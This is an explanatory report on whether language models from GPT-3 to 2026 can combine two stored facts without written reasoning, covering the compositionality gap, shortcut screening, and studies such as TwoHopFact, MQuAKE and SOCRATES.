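# Two-hop factual questions answered without written reasoning: language models from 2020 to 2026

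## What a two-hop question tests and how it is scored

Large language models learn many facts while being trained to predict text. A two-hop question tests whether a model can combine two of those facts. The first fact leads to an intermediate item, and the second fact, about that item, gives the answer. The usual example is "Who is the spouse of the performer of *Imagine*?" John Lennon performed the song, and he married Yoko Ono. *Imagine*, which the question names, is the head entity, and Yoko Ono is the answer. Lennon is the bridge entity, which links the two facts and which the question describes but doesn't name.

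Models do well on two-hop questions when they can first write out their steps, which researchers call chain of thought. In the harder test, the model must answer at once, without writing any steps in its output or in hidden text that the user never sees. An answer given this way is called a latent answer. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, explain why this test matters. People who oversee AI systems can read a written chain of thought. If a model could not combine two facts silently, the much longer reasoning behind a seriously harmful act would probably have to appear in writing. Researchers have been putting two-hop questions to models since the GPT-3 generation of 2020, and whether the models have improved depends a good deal on the scoring method.

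### Two facts in one pass

A model's weights are the numbers, often billions, that are set during training and stay fixed afterwards. They contain no readable entry stating that John Lennon performed *Imagine*. Saying that the weights store this fact means that the model completes "The performer of *Imagine* is" with the right name when nothing in the prompt supplies it. *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (2024) uses the usual notation, which writes a fact as a triplet of subject, relation and object. A two-hop question chains two triplets that share an item.

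Supplying the facts in the prompt makes a two-hop question a different test. *ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish and colleagues, 2026) tests models on questions such as "In what year was the director of Jaws born?" both with the facts in the prompt and with the facts only in the weights. It reports the two sets of scores separately because models do far better when the facts are in the prompt. Everything below concerns facts in the weights unless otherwise noted.

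A model writes in tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and runs one forward pass for each token. In a forward pass, the text so far, converted to lists of numbers, goes through a stack of layers in a fixed order, and the model then assigns a probability to every possible next token. Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta, has 32 layers, and the 70B version has 80. Chain of thought gives the model many passes, and once it has written "John Lennon", the name is part of the text that the next pass takes in. For a latent answer, the model has to do both lookups in the right order within a single pass. A name like "Yoko Ono" takes more than one token and so more than one pass, but the first token already commits the model to an answer.

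If a model stores the fact about the song in layer 20 and the fact about the marriage in layer 10, then by the time it has identified Lennon, it has already passed the layer where it could look up his wife. Balesni and colleagues point out that if facts were spread evenly across the layers, about half of all pairs would be in a workable order, and probably more, since a model may store a fact in several places. Layer order alone would therefore predict a success rate of at least 50%.

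Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, looked for the two steps inside models of 7 to 70 billion weights. They found the bridge entity mostly in the early layers, at the end of the phrase that describes it, and the answer in later layers, at the last word of the question. They then took the internal state from a late layer on a failed question and put it back into an earlier layer, which in effect gave the model extra layers. For up to 66% of the failed questions, at least one choice of layers produced the right answer. That figure is an upper limit, because in ordinary use nobody knows in advance which layers to choose.

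*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a somewhat different diagnosis, based on a small eight-layer model trained from scratch on invented facts. The model's upper layers had learned only to turn an answer that was already present into output, so they had not learned to look up facts about a bridge entity. The failure went away in this setting when the researchers ran the internal state through the same layers a second time, a design known as a looped transformer.

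### Raw accuracy and the compositionality gap

Raw two-hop accuracy is the share of all two-hop questions that a model answers correctly. It is easy to compute and hard to interpret, since a model can miss a question either because it lacks one of the facts or because it has both and does not combine them. The compositionality gap isolates the second kind of failure:

$$\text{gap} = 1 - P(\text{two-hop correct} \mid \text{both single facts correct})$$

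The term comes from a 2022 paper by Ofir Press and colleagues. This report uses the definition that Khandelwal and Pavlick apply to newer models in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025). To compute it, a tester asks for each fact on its own ("Who performed *Imagine*?", "Who is John Lennon's spouse?") and counts the two-hop question only if the model gets both right. Under this rule, called the one-hop filter, a model "knows" a fact if it answers the single question correctly.

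One measure can show improvement when the other does not. For example, an older and a newer model might each answer 1,000 invented questions, assuming that neither ever gets a two-hop question right without knowing both facts.

| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Questions with both facts known | 500 | 800 |
| Of these, two-hop question correct | 150 | 240 |
| Raw accuracy | 15% | 24% |
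| Compositionality gap | 70% | 70% |
| Known but not combined, as a share of all 1,000 | 35% | 56% |

Raw accuracy equals the share of questions for which a model knows both facts, times one minus the gap. It rises by more than half, from 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 for the older model to 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 for the newer one. The gap is unchanged at 0.7, because each model combines three in ten of the pairs that it knows. The newer model was trained on more text or retained more of it, but it is no better at combining facts. With real data, the formula needs another term for questions that a model gets right while missing one of the single facts. A large value for this term suggests that the model is reaching some answers without combining the two facts.

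The last row is easy to misread. Khandelwal and Pavlick's chart shows the gap as a share of only the questions whose single facts are all correct. Their text defines it as the proportion of examples where the single facts are right and the combination is wrong, which a reader could take as a proportion of all examples. On that reading, the newer model looks much worse than the older one. Comparing gaps across studies requires checking the denominator of each.

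Success is often low even on questions that pass the filter. In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026), the bridge entity is always one of 100,000 individuals, and a typical question is "When is the birthday of X's friend?" In most settings, the model rarely answers this combined question correctly, even when it separately gives the right name for the friend and the right birthday for that friend.

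However, the filter makes models harder to compare, because they know different facts and so each is scored on its own set of questions. Suppose that the older model has 500 questions and a gap of 70%, and that the newer model has 800 questions, including all of those 500. The newer model combines the facts in 200 of the shared questions but in only 40 of the other 300, which would tend to involve more obscure people and places. Its gap is 60% on the shared questions, ten points better than the older model's, but 70% overall, which hides the gain. Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, consider such comparisons across different subsets misleading, and when they rank models they use only the questions whose single facts all of those models know. I think this has a drawback too, because the questions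 are then limited to what the least knowledgeable model knows, and each model added to the ranking can shrink the set further.

### Right answers that skip the bridge

*Imagine* is useful as an illustration but makes a poor test item, because Yoko Ono's name appears near the song's title in many articles and a model could learn that pairing directly, without using Lennon. A shortcut is a route to the right answer that skips the bridge entity, and Yang and colleagues distinguish two kinds. In one, the head entity and the answer often occur together in the training text. In the other, the wording of the question favours a common answer whatever the head entity is. A question about which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born is open to both, since the answer, the United States, is her own country and also a good guess for any question about a host country.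 Either kind of shortcut makes the gap look smaller than it is.

Biran and colleagues screen for shortcuts by deleting parts of the question. They give the model "The spouse of the performer is" and "The spouse of Imagine is", and if it still answers Yoko Ono, they discard the question. They screen separately for each of their six models, so the sets of questions differ, ranging from 70,334 to 74,056 of the original 82,020. These differences did not harm their study of what happens inside each model, but they would matter in a ranking. To build their shortcut-free dataset, SOCRATES, Yang and colleagues use a similar deletion test against guessing and also search large bodies of training text for documents that contain both the head entity and the answer. Both screens probably also discard some real successes, since a model that could have guessed an answer may still have worked it out.

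The same worry applies when a model answers from supplied documents. Tao, Yuan and colleagues (2026) argue in *REALHOP* that a correct final answer does not by itself establish that the model used every step. There is also some evidence that models can reach an answer directly, without the intermediate step. When Llama 3 3B correctly gave the birth year of a film's director, Khandelwal and Pavlick found no trace of the director in its intermediate layers. In a task that went from a word to its opposite to the Spanish translation, however, the opposite showed up clearly. A missing trace is weaker evidence than a present one, because the method detects only information in a form it can read.

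A model can also get answers right by luck. The chance baseline is the score it would reach if it ignored the link between the particular question and its answer. If a third of the answers in a test were "United States", a model that always gave that answer would score 33%. For answers such as surnames the baseline is close to zero, but it still matters when scores are low, since a score of 5% is only slightly better than a baseline of 3%. Balesni and colleagues, who taught models facts about fictional people, set their baseline by shuffling the answers among the questions. They then compared the probabilities the model gave to the true and shuffled answers. If the probabilities are similar, the model has learned what sort of answer to give, such as a city, but not which one. They also warn that a model may fail because of an artificial set-up when it would have succeeded with facts learned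 in the ordinary way.

### Keeping the model from reasoning

The simplest way to prevent written reasoning is to prompt for only the answer. Balesni and colleagues tell the model to answer "directly, without any other text before or after your answer". Yang and colleagues turn the question into a sentence with a blank at the end and tell the model to write only what goes in the blank. They chose this format after trying several by hand. Khandelwal and Pavlick give no instruction in their main experiments. Instead, they show the model ten solved examples, each containing only an input and its output, and let it continue the pattern.

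A model told to answer without reasoning may still write a short chain of thought. Asked for the national anthem of the country where a certain college is located, it may first state that the college is in India and then name India's anthem. Yang and colleagues count a response as correct if the right answer appears anywhere in it, so this one would pass. They therefore added a check that discards any response in which the bridge entity (here, India) comes before the answer. They also discard responses that list several candidate answers, as in a multiple-choice quiz.

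Tests of newer models need a further control, because many of these models reason in a separate stretch of text before the visible answer. Testers can switch this reasoning off in open models, as Detkov and colleagues did for all 15 of theirs. With a commercial model, they can request no reasoning and check that the provider reports zero reasoning tokens, though outsiders cannot verify that count. Testers of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did this in September 2026.

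### Comparing one generation with the next

Comparing an older model with a newer one can show a difference in how well they combine facts only if both are tested with the same questions, one-hop filter, prompt and control on reasoning.

A model's score depends on the mix of questions, because difficulty varies with the type of bridge entity. The best models that Yang and colleagues tested combined over 80% of the pairs of facts they knew when the bridge was a country, but about 6% when it was a year. The same model would score roughly 43% on a test with equal numbers of each, and about 13% if one question in ten had a country as the bridge and the rest a year. Keeping the questions fixed avoids this problem, but a published test can end up in the training text of later models.

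A study that applies the filter measures something different from one that does not. In the worked example, the newer model scores 24% without the filter and 30% with it. Ideally, the questions left after filtering are also the same in both studies, for the reason the shared 500 showed.

Khandelwal and Pavlick tried several prompt templates on Llama 3 3B and found no significant difference. But when they put a short description of the task before the examples, the gap shrank faster as models grew larger, and Llama 3 70B came much closer to closing it. So a change of wording that has no effect on a small model can still alter the apparent trend from small models to large ones, which is what a comparison across generations is meant to measure.

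The control on reasoning probably has the largest effect of the four. On a mixture of four tasks, two of them factual, Khandelwal and Pavlick measured a gap of 49% for GPT-4o, which answered immediately, and 18% for o4-mini, an OpenAI model from about the same period that could use up to 2,000 tokens for reasoning. The two models differ in other ways, and OpenAI has published too little about either to determine how much of the 31-point difference is due to reasoning. But a newer model that used hidden reasoning on some of the questions would show a smaller gap even if it were no better than its predecessor at answering in a single pass.

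## The first evidence: GPT-3-era models and the TwoHopFact study, 2020 to early 2024

OpenAI introduced GPT-3 in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which included tests of how many facts the model could recall with no documents to consult and no extra training on the test questions, a setting called closed-book. The questions came from TriviaQA, WebQuestions and Natural Questions. None of these collections supplies the single facts behind a composed question, so their scores can't show whether GPT-3 combined facts that it knew. The TriviaQA score may also overstate the model's recall. *Can Generative Pre-trained Language Models Serve as Knowledge Bases for Closed-book QA?* (2021) raises the possibility that GPT-3's training text, a huge crawl of the internet, already contained most of TriviaQA's test questions and their answers.

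*Prompting GPT-3 To Be Reliable* (Si, Gan and colleagues, 2022) provides a closer match. It tested code-davinci-002, a later relative of GPT-3 that the paper calls GPT-3 and that was also known as Codex and GPT-3.5. The closed-book tests included HotpotQA, where most questions need facts from two Wikipedia articles. The model saw solved examples and returned only an answer, which had to match the accepted one exactly. It got 73.8% of TriviaQA right, 40.5% of Natural Questions and 29.8% of HotpotQA.

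The drop from 73.8% to 29.8% can't be attributed to the extra step alone, because the collections differ in too many other ways and Si and colleagues applied no one-hop filter to these scores. A model with no compositionality gap would score about 30% on two-hop questions if it knew each single fact with a probability of 55% (0.55 × 0.55 ≈ 0.30), and a model that knew every fact would score the same with a gap of 70%. HotpotQA also includes comparison questions, which have no bridge entity.

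In a Carnegie Mellon study, *Understanding and Improving Zero-shot Multi-hop Reasoning in Generative Question Answering* (2022), researchers asked the same models multi-hop questions and their single-hop parts, and the answers often disagreed. Models trained only on single-hop questions did poorly on multi-hop ones, but improved when they were also trained on single-hop questions strung together or on the equivalent database queries. The researchers concluded that multi-hop reasoning doesn't emerge naturally in such models. That conclusion may not apply to GPT-3, which worked from prompts alone, because the models in the study were trained on question answering. The compositionality-gap paper by Press and colleagues is from the same period, but none of the figures here come from it.

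### Models that outsiders can no longer query

This record is thin, and outside researchers can't add to it through OpenAI's standard service. OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists 4 January 2024 as the shutdown date for davinci and curie, two of the original GPT-3 models, and for their instruction-following successors text-davinci-001, 002 and 003. The model that Si and colleagues tested appears there twice, under 23 March 2023 and 4 January 2024. Microsoft sold some of the same models through its Azure cloud, and its *Azure OpenAI Service deprecated models* lists 14 June 2024 as the retirement date for text-davinci-002, text-davinci-003 and code-davinci-002.

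OpenAI also scheduled the replacement models davinci-002, babbage-002 and gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct to shut down on 28 September 2026, and gpt-3.5-turbo on 23 October 2026. They were different models from the ones they replaced, so a score for davinci-002 would not have been a score for GPT-3 anyway.

As a result, nobody outside OpenAI can run a test designed since 2024 on the original GPT-3. Si and colleagues released their model's predictions, so others can still rescore those answers, but applying a one-hop filter would require asking the model new questions.

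### The unedited baselines in MQuAKE

GPT-J is an exception among models of the period because anyone can still download and run it. Ben Wang and Aran Komatsuzaki released the 6-billion-weight model in 2021, and *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) uses it for experiments on several hundred two-hop questions.

Those questions come from *MQuAKE* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark for studying knowledge editing. Knowledge editing means changing a fact that a model has stored, usually by altering a small part of its weights. If an edit changes the British Prime Minister from Boris Johnson to Rishi Sunak, the model should also give a new answer about who is married to the Prime Minister. To measure the effect of an edit, the researchers first tested the unedited models, and those baselines are useful here.

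The researchers drew chains of two, three or four facts from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and kept to the 20% of entities with the most links in Wikipedia. They then applied a one-hop filter specific to GPT-J, removing every chain that contained a fact GPT-J couldn't recall after seeing eight solved examples. ChatGPT wrote three phrasings of each multi-hop question, and the researchers counted a chain as correct if the model got any of the three right.

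On the main test set of 3,000 chains, GPT-J answered 40.5% correctly without written reasoning. It could recall each individual fact in the chains, so in the other 59.5% of cases it failed to combine them. This failure rate is roughly the closest MQuAKE comes to measuring a compositionality gap for a model of this generation. The 40.5% score is generous because the model had three chances at each question. Also, only 1,135 of the 3,000 chains have two hops.

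Zhong and colleagues break the baseline down by chain length only for answers with a chain of thought. On these, GPT-J scored 39.5% on two hops, 31.1% on three and 52.4% on four. If the model were following the chain, four-hop questions should be the hardest, because each extra fact is another chance to go wrong. Guessing may explain the result. The answers to the paper's three four-hop examples are Asia, English and Washington, D.C., which are all good guesses for a question about a continent, a language or a capital. Some of GPT-J's correct answers were therefore probably guesses, and the same is likely true of those it gave without written steps. Overall, written steps made little difference to GPT-J on this set: it scored 39.5% with them and 40.5% without.

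A smaller set in the same benchmark is closer to a pure two-hop test, since 1,421 of its 1,868 questions have two hops. It is built from facts that changed between 2021 and 2023. On this set, GPT-J scored 34.3% when it answered directly and 46.8% with a chain of thought. The researchers again kept only facts that GPT-J could recall, but they accepted outdated answers, and the changed facts cover only six relations, such as who heads a government.

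Vicuna-7B, a chat model built on Meta's LLaMA-7B, got 30.2% of the main set right. It knew all the single facts for only 62.4% of the chains, because Zhong and colleagues had chosen the chains to suit GPT-J. Vicuna therefore combined the facts in at most 48% of the chains it knew (30.2 / 62.4), which assumes that all of its right answers fell on those chains. That would beat GPT-J's 40.5%, although Vicuna's raw accuracy is ten points lower. If Vicuna also guessed correctly on about 13% of the chains where it lacked a fact, its rate on the known chains falls to GPT-J's level. The paper doesn't report how many of Vicuna's right answers fell on chains whose facts it knew, so either model could have been better at combining facts.

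Zhong and colleagues test GPT-3.5 only with MeLLo, an editing method that has the model write out sub-questions one at a time and check each answer against a list of edited facts. The model's score of 52.1% therefore belongs with chain-of-thought results, and the paper gives no direct-answer baseline for it.

The results after editing also affect how to interpret the baselines. An editing method called ROME rewrites part of the single layer it identifies as holding a fact. After ROME's edits, GPT-J could state every fact, including the new ones, for 84.6% of the chains. If it had combined these facts as often as it combined the original ones, it would have answered about 34% of the multi-hop questions (0.846 × 0.405). It answered 7.4%. Perhaps ROME stored the new facts in a form that GPT-J could state but not combine with other facts. Or perhaps many of the original successes never depended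 on the single facts, so changing those facts didn't change the answer. Accuracy scores can't distinguish these explanations because they don't record how the model reached its answer.

### Looking for the bridge entity inside LLaMA-2

In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (February 2024), researchers at Google DeepMind, University College London and Tel Aviv University studied how models reach their answers. They examined the numbers that pass between a model's layers while it reads a two-hop prompt, rather than marking its answers. This requires access to the weights, which OpenAI never released for GPT-3, so they used Meta's open LLaMA-2 models, with 7, 13 and 70 billion weights.

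The TwoHopFact dataset has 45,595 two-hop prompts built from Wikidata. The prompts are unfinished sentences, such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", where the bridge entity is Stevie Wonder and the answer is his mother, Lula. Each is paired with a one-hop prompt that names the bridge entity, here "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". The prompts fall into 52 types, including the birth city of a novel's author and the stock exchange that lists a video game's developer. For facts that change, such as who runs a company, the dataset uses the answer as of 1 January 2022, to fit the period of LLaMA-2's training data.

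They first tested whether the model recalls Stevie Wonder on reading "the singer of 'Superstition'". The step that turns the last layer's output into token probabilities also works on earlier layers, so the researchers applied it to every layer at the point where the phrase ends and noted the probability of the first token of the bridge entity's name. They called the result the entity recall score:

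$$\text{EntRec}^l = \log \text{softmax}\big(\text{LayerNorm}(x^l)\,W_U\big)_{\text{first token of bridge}}$$

Here $x^l$ is the output of layer $l$ at the end of the phrase, LayerNorm is a rescaling step, and $W_U$ is the matrix that turns an internal state into a score for each token.

The TwoHopFact study changed the phrase "the singer of 'Superstition'" and checked whether the score for Stevie Wonder fell. One version swapped the song, giving "the singer of 'Thriller'", and the other swapped the relation, giving "a plagiarist of 'Superstition'". A model that didn't know who sang "Superstition" would score higher on the original prompt about half the time. The relation swap seems the more demanding check, because a model that merely associates the title with Stevie Wonder, without registering that the prompt is about the singer, could still pass the song swap.

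### Whether the model uses what it recalls

To test the second hop, the researchers asked whether a stronger trace of Stevie Wonder moves the model's answer closer to what it would say about Stevie Wonder's mother. They needed a measure of closeness, which they called the consistency score. It compares the probabilities that the model gives to every possible next token after the two-hop prompt ($p_{2H}$) with those after the one-hop prompt ($p_{1H}$):

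$$\text{CnstScore} = -\tfrac{1}{2}H(p_{2H}, p_{1H}) - \tfrac{1}{2}H(p_{1H}, p_{2H})$$

$H$ is the cross-entropy, which grows as two sets of probabilities diverge, so a higher consistency score means more similar answers. They then shifted the internal state at one layer in the direction that raises the recall score fastest:

$$\hat{x}^l(\alpha) = x^l + \alpha\,\nabla_{x^l}\text{EntRec}^l$$

and calculated whether the consistency score begins to rise as $\alpha$ increases from zero. If it does, the prompt counts as a success for the second hop. The chance rate is again one half, and a model with random weights scored about that.

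The table gives the share of prompts that passed each test at the best layer, and how many of the 52 prompt types had a share above 0.8.

| | Chance | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hop, song swapped | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| First hop, relation swapped | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Second hop | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| Types above 0.8, first hop, song swapped | | 18 | 25 | 34 |
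| Types above 0.8, first hop, relation swapped | | 21 | 27 | 38 |
| Types above 0.8, second hop | | 10 | 7 | 5 |

The first hop improves with model size on both versions of the test, and nearly all of the gain in the overall rate comes between 13 and 70 billion parameters. The second hop does not improve, and the number of prompt types with strong second-hop evidence falls from ten to five.

The researchers also counted how often a prompt passed both tests, which would happen a quarter of the time by chance. For the smallest model, the joint rate peaked at 0.46 with the song swap and 0.38 with the relation swap. At 70 billion weights, the relation-swap rate rose to 0.43, while the song-swap rate didn't improve. These rates are above chance but close to what two unrelated tests would give. Multiplying the smallest model's separate rates yields 0.45 for the song swap (0.71 × 0.64) and 0.40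 for the relation swap (0.63 × 0.64). The comparison is rough because the peaks come from different layers, but it gives no evidence that the model was more likely to use the bridge entity on prompts where it recalled that entity well.

Rates were much higher than average for some types of prompt. For questions about the president of the country with a given national anthem, the second-hop rate was at least 0.82 at every model size. With the largest model and the song swap, 12 of the 52 types passed the researchers' threshold for strong evidence of both hops. According to the paper's abstract, the pathway is used in more than 80% of the prompts of such types, but the threshold for the joint rate was 0.64 (0.8 × 0.8).

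### Why internal recall is not accuracy

The figures in the table do not measure how often the models answered correctly. A prompt passes the first test if the probability of "Stevie" is higher before the swap than after it, however small both probabilities are. A difference between one in a million and one in a hundred thousand counts as much as one between 10% and 90%. The second test measures only the direction in which the answer starts to move after a tiny push, so every prompt could pass without the push ever changing the word the model outputs.

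The consistency score also doesn't measure whether answers are correct. If a model wrongly gives "Mary" as the name of Stevie Wonder's mother in response to both prompts, its answers are perfectly consistent. The researchers chose this deliberately, because accuracy would have told them nothing about the second hop wherever the model had the single fact wrong, and it would have depended on which spellings and names they accepted as correct. They could therefore use all 45,595 prompts without a one-hop filter, but the results can't be converted into a compositionality gap.

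Accuracy on these prompts would have been a flawed measure, because a model can complete some of them, such as "The president of Somalia was born in the country of", by copying a word from the question. The researchers didn't screen out such prompts, but they had less need to because they weren't measuring accuracy.

The tests could also make the models look worse than they are. The recall score follows only the first token of a name and works one layer at a time. *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* acknowledges that a model may hold the same information in another form or pass it along another route, so the measured effects may be a lower bound. However, the 7-billion-weight model's peak of 0.71 on the song swap came from the last layer. No later layer remains to use the name, so some of the recall that the first test detects can't contribute to the answer.

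The researchers also checked whether their scores measured what they were meant to. In the smallest model, raising the recall score in most middle and late layers made the model more likely to write the bridge entity's name when the phrase was followed by a comma, as in "the singer of 'Superstition', Stevie Wonder". When they named the singer in the prompt, the consistency score rose, as expected if the model then had only one fact left to look up.

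### What a flat second hop implied about scaling

In early 2024, the result gave a reason to doubt that size alone would produce models that combine facts well. The researchers interpreted it to mean that larger models were better at identifying the singer but no better at using his identity to find his mother. They suggested that the cause might be a fundamental limitation in the models' architecture or training. They proposed investigating training data, training objectives that reward the use of stored knowledge, and different model designs.

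A prompt counts as two-hop reasoning only if it passes both tests, so the joint rate at any layer can't exceed the second-hop rate at that layer. The second-hop rate peaked at 0.61 in the largest model, so even flawless recall of the bridge entity would have left the joint rate at 0.61 or below. If the second-hop rate really didn't depend on model size, making models larger would bring steadily smaller gains in the joint rate.

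It was less clear how far to trust that condition. The evidence came from three models in one family, and the largest had 70 billion weights, fewer than half of GPT-3's 175 billion. The test of the second hop was also cruder than the test of the first, since it measured only whether a push helped, not by how much. A larger model could make far better use of the bridge entity on the same prompts where a smaller model already used it, and still get the same score. Settling the question would require measuring accuracy across a wider range of model sizes, on questions whose single facts the model knows. Researchers ran such tests on later models.

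## A test built to exclude shortcuts: SOCRATES, 2024

The TwoHopFact study examined the internals of models without scoring their answers, so it could not show whether larger models get more two-hop questions right. The same team, Yang and colleagues, scored answers in its next study, released in November 2024. They tested 41 models on a new dataset called SOCRATES (Shortcut-Free Latent Reasoning), which kept 7,232 of roughly 100,000 initial questions.

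### How a model could skip the year

The study's running example is an unfinished sentence that should end with the country that hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The right completion is "the United States", because she was born in 1984 and Los Angeles hosted the Games that year. A model that combines the two facts recalls 1984 from her name and then the host country from 1984.

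A model could also reach the correct answer without the year, either from Johansson's nationality or by guessing a common host. Its training text might include a page on major events in the United States in 1984 that lists both the Games and her birth. Replacing Johansson with a French actor born in 1984 would expose a model that relies on nationality, because it would answer "France", but not one that always guesses the United States.

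The researchers dealt with the link between name and answer when they built the dataset, and with guessing when they scored each model.

### How the questions were chosen

Yang and colleagues searched Wikidata for pairs of facts that are each well known but seldom appear together in ordinary writing. Birth years suit this well because thousands of notable people share each one, and a page about a Filipino composer is unlikely to mention who won the chemistry prize in the year he was born. The researchers avoided second facts with only a few possible answers, such as a blood type, because a guess would often be right. They left out relations with several correct answers, such as a person's children, and chains whose ends have an obvious direct link, such as a novel and the creator of its main character, who is usually the novel's author. They also left out facts that change, such as marriages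 and chief executives, so that the correct answers would be the same for models trained up to different dates. The Johansson question fails these rules because the United States is also the country of her birth.

Some names make the bridge entity, here a country, easy to guess. The University of Washington is an obvious example, and "Washington" probably often appears near "The Star-Spangled Banner" in text. The researchers therefore dropped any question for which either of two cheaper models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku, guessed the country from the name alone. Names that passed this filter include Natalie Portman, who was born in Israel, and the International Graduate School of English, which is in South Korea.

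Then came the co-occurrence filter. Two names co-occur if they appear in the same document. Let $E_1$ be all the names Wikidata lists for the head entity, $E_3$ all the names for the answer, and $N(a,b)$ the number of documents that contain both $a$ and $b$. A question stays only if

$$\sum_{a \in E_1}\sum_{b \in E_3} N(a,b) = 0$$

A single document containing both the head and the answer is enough to remove a question. Most developers keep their models' training text private, so the researchers searched six public training collections instead, including those behind GPT-2, Google's T5 and the open models BLOOM and OLMo. Together these hold about 4.8 billion distinct documents. To ensure that each single fact had some support, the researchers also required the head and the bridge to appear together somewhere in Dolma, the largest of the collections, and the bridge and the answer to do the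 same.

About 32,000 questions remained, and most of them had a year as the bridge. The researchers removed many of these, but years are still the bridge in 6,975 of the final 7,232 questions (96%). The bridge is a country in 166 questions, a university in 58 and a city in 33. Only seven questions ask which country hosted the Summer Olympics in a person's birth year, as the Johansson example does.

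### Scoring a model

Yang and colleagues apply the one-hop filter separately to each model, using prompts for the two single facts. They call the success rate on the remaining questions "latent composability", which is one minus the compositionality gap, calculated after some further exclusions.

The main exclusion uses the deletion test to remove guesses. For the Olympics question, the model is also given one version with "the person" in place of Johansson's name and another that says only "the year" without identifying it. If the model answers the full question correctly and also gets either trimmed version right, the question does not count for that model.

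The paper illustrates this with completions from Qwen 2 72B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. When asked who won the Nobel Prize in Physics in the year Turid Balke was born (1921), the model answered Albert Einstein. It gave the same answer when the prompt contained no name or year, so the researchers did not count it as a success. When asked for the chemistry laureate in the year the composer Ryan Cayabyab was born (1954), the model correctly answered Linus Pauling. Without the composer's name, it answered Theodore Richards, so the researchers counted Pauling as a success.

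This rule removes only right answers. A wrong answer stays in the count even if the question was guessable, which lowers the score, but only slightly when scores are low. Suppose a model knows both facts for 1,000 questions and gets 100 right, 40 of them guessable. Its score is 60 out of 960, or 6.3%. If 60 of its 900 failures were also guessable and the researchers dropped those too, the score would be 60 out of 900, or 6.7%.

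### Scores with and without written steps

The 41 models come from nine families. The closed models are Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and Flash. The open models have 2 billion to 123 billion parameters and belong to the Mistral, Mixtral, Qwen, Yi, Gemma and OLMo families.

Even the best two models scored low. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 434 questions correctly, a latent composability of 8.4%, and GPT-4o answered 438, or 7.6%. GPT-4o's rate is lower because it knew more of the single facts and so had more usable questions, about 5,800 compared with about 5,200 for Claude (correct answers divided by the rate).

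The same models could combine the facts in writing. When the prompt asked for a step-by-step explanation before the answer, GPT-4o's rate rose from 7.6% to 92.8%. Hardly any question had a right direct answer and a wrong written one. In 96% of Claude's failures with written steps, it had written the wrong bridge entity. It had given the right one when asked for that fact alone, because the one-hop filter removed questions where it hadn't. So when written reasoning fails, it mostly fails at the first lookup. Once the model has written the right year, it nearly always gets the second lookup right.

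The researchers also told Claude to think step by step "only internally", with a hint to work out the person's birth year and use it. It scored 6.1%, no better than before. The likely explanation, from the layer experiments of Biran and colleagues, is that a model working silently may identify the bridge entity too late in the forward pass to use it.

To see how much shortcuts had mattered, Yang and colleagues built a second dataset with nearly the same mix of question types, but without the co-occurrence filter or the other screens against shortcuts, and scored it with the one-hop filter alone. Averaged across models, latent composability was about three times as high as on SOCRATES. This difference is a fairly loose upper bound on the effect of shortcuts in this comparison, so they may account for less than two thirds of the successes on the looser test. People who appear in the same document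 as a Nobel laureate tend to have a great deal written about them, and models may combine facts better when they have learned more about the person.

### Countries and years

Success rates vary greatly around the average, depending on the type of bridge. The published abstract of Yang and colleagues gives 80% for countries and 5% for years, and the detailed results show the same split, with slightly higher figures for both models. The last two columns of the table show how steeply, across all the models, the success rate rises with the number of questions for which a model knows both facts. These slopes are on a normalized scale, where zero means no rise.

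| Bridge entity | Questions | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, direct | GPT-4o, direct | Slope, direct answers | Slope, written steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 166 | 82.6% | 84.5% | 0.78 | 0.67 |
| City | 33 | too few | too few | 0.27 | 0.32 |
| University | 58 | too few | too few | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| Year | 6,975 | 6.7% | 5.7% | 0.02 | 0.70 |

When models write out their steps, those that know more facts combine them better, whether a year or a country links the facts. When models answer directly, this holds for countries but almost completely fails for years, so a model could learn thousands more birth years and prize winners and still combine about as few of them as before.

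The country questions also account for a disproportionate share of the headline score. If GPT-4o knew both facts for 110 of the 166, its 84.5% would amount to 93 right answers, about a fifth of its 438 successes from 2% of its usable questions. A sample of 110 has a margin of error of several points either way, so the difference between Claude and GPT-4o on countries is not meaningful.

The reason countries are so much easier isn't settled. Yang and colleagues suggest that country facts may appear in combination more often in training data, since a page about a Cambodian institution often goes on to discuss Cambodia. In experiments that teach models invented facts, training on combined facts made the models better at combining facts later. Yang and colleagues note that nobody had tested whether the same happens in ordinary training.

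The researchers took Mistral 7B's internal state at the end of a phrase such as "the year Scarlett Johansson was born", inserted it into an unrelated prompt in place of a placeholder word, and let the model continue. If the continuation names the bridge entity, the state must have contained it in readable form. Countries came out more often than years, which fits the accuracy figures. This places at least part of the difficulty in the first hop, which the TwoHopFact study had found improves with model size. However, the test covered only one small model, and it misses anything the state holds in a less direct form.

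The comparison between country and year questions is also confounded, because they ask for different kinds of answers. The country questions ask for an anthem, a numeric country code or a founding year, while the year questions ask for prize winners, host cities, host countries and host leaders. SOCRATES never asks for the same kind of answer through both a country and a year, so the low score on year questions could come from the year, the prize winners, or the pairing of the two. The one-hop filter rules out ignorance of the winner, because the model has already named the 1954 laureate when the prompt contained "1954".

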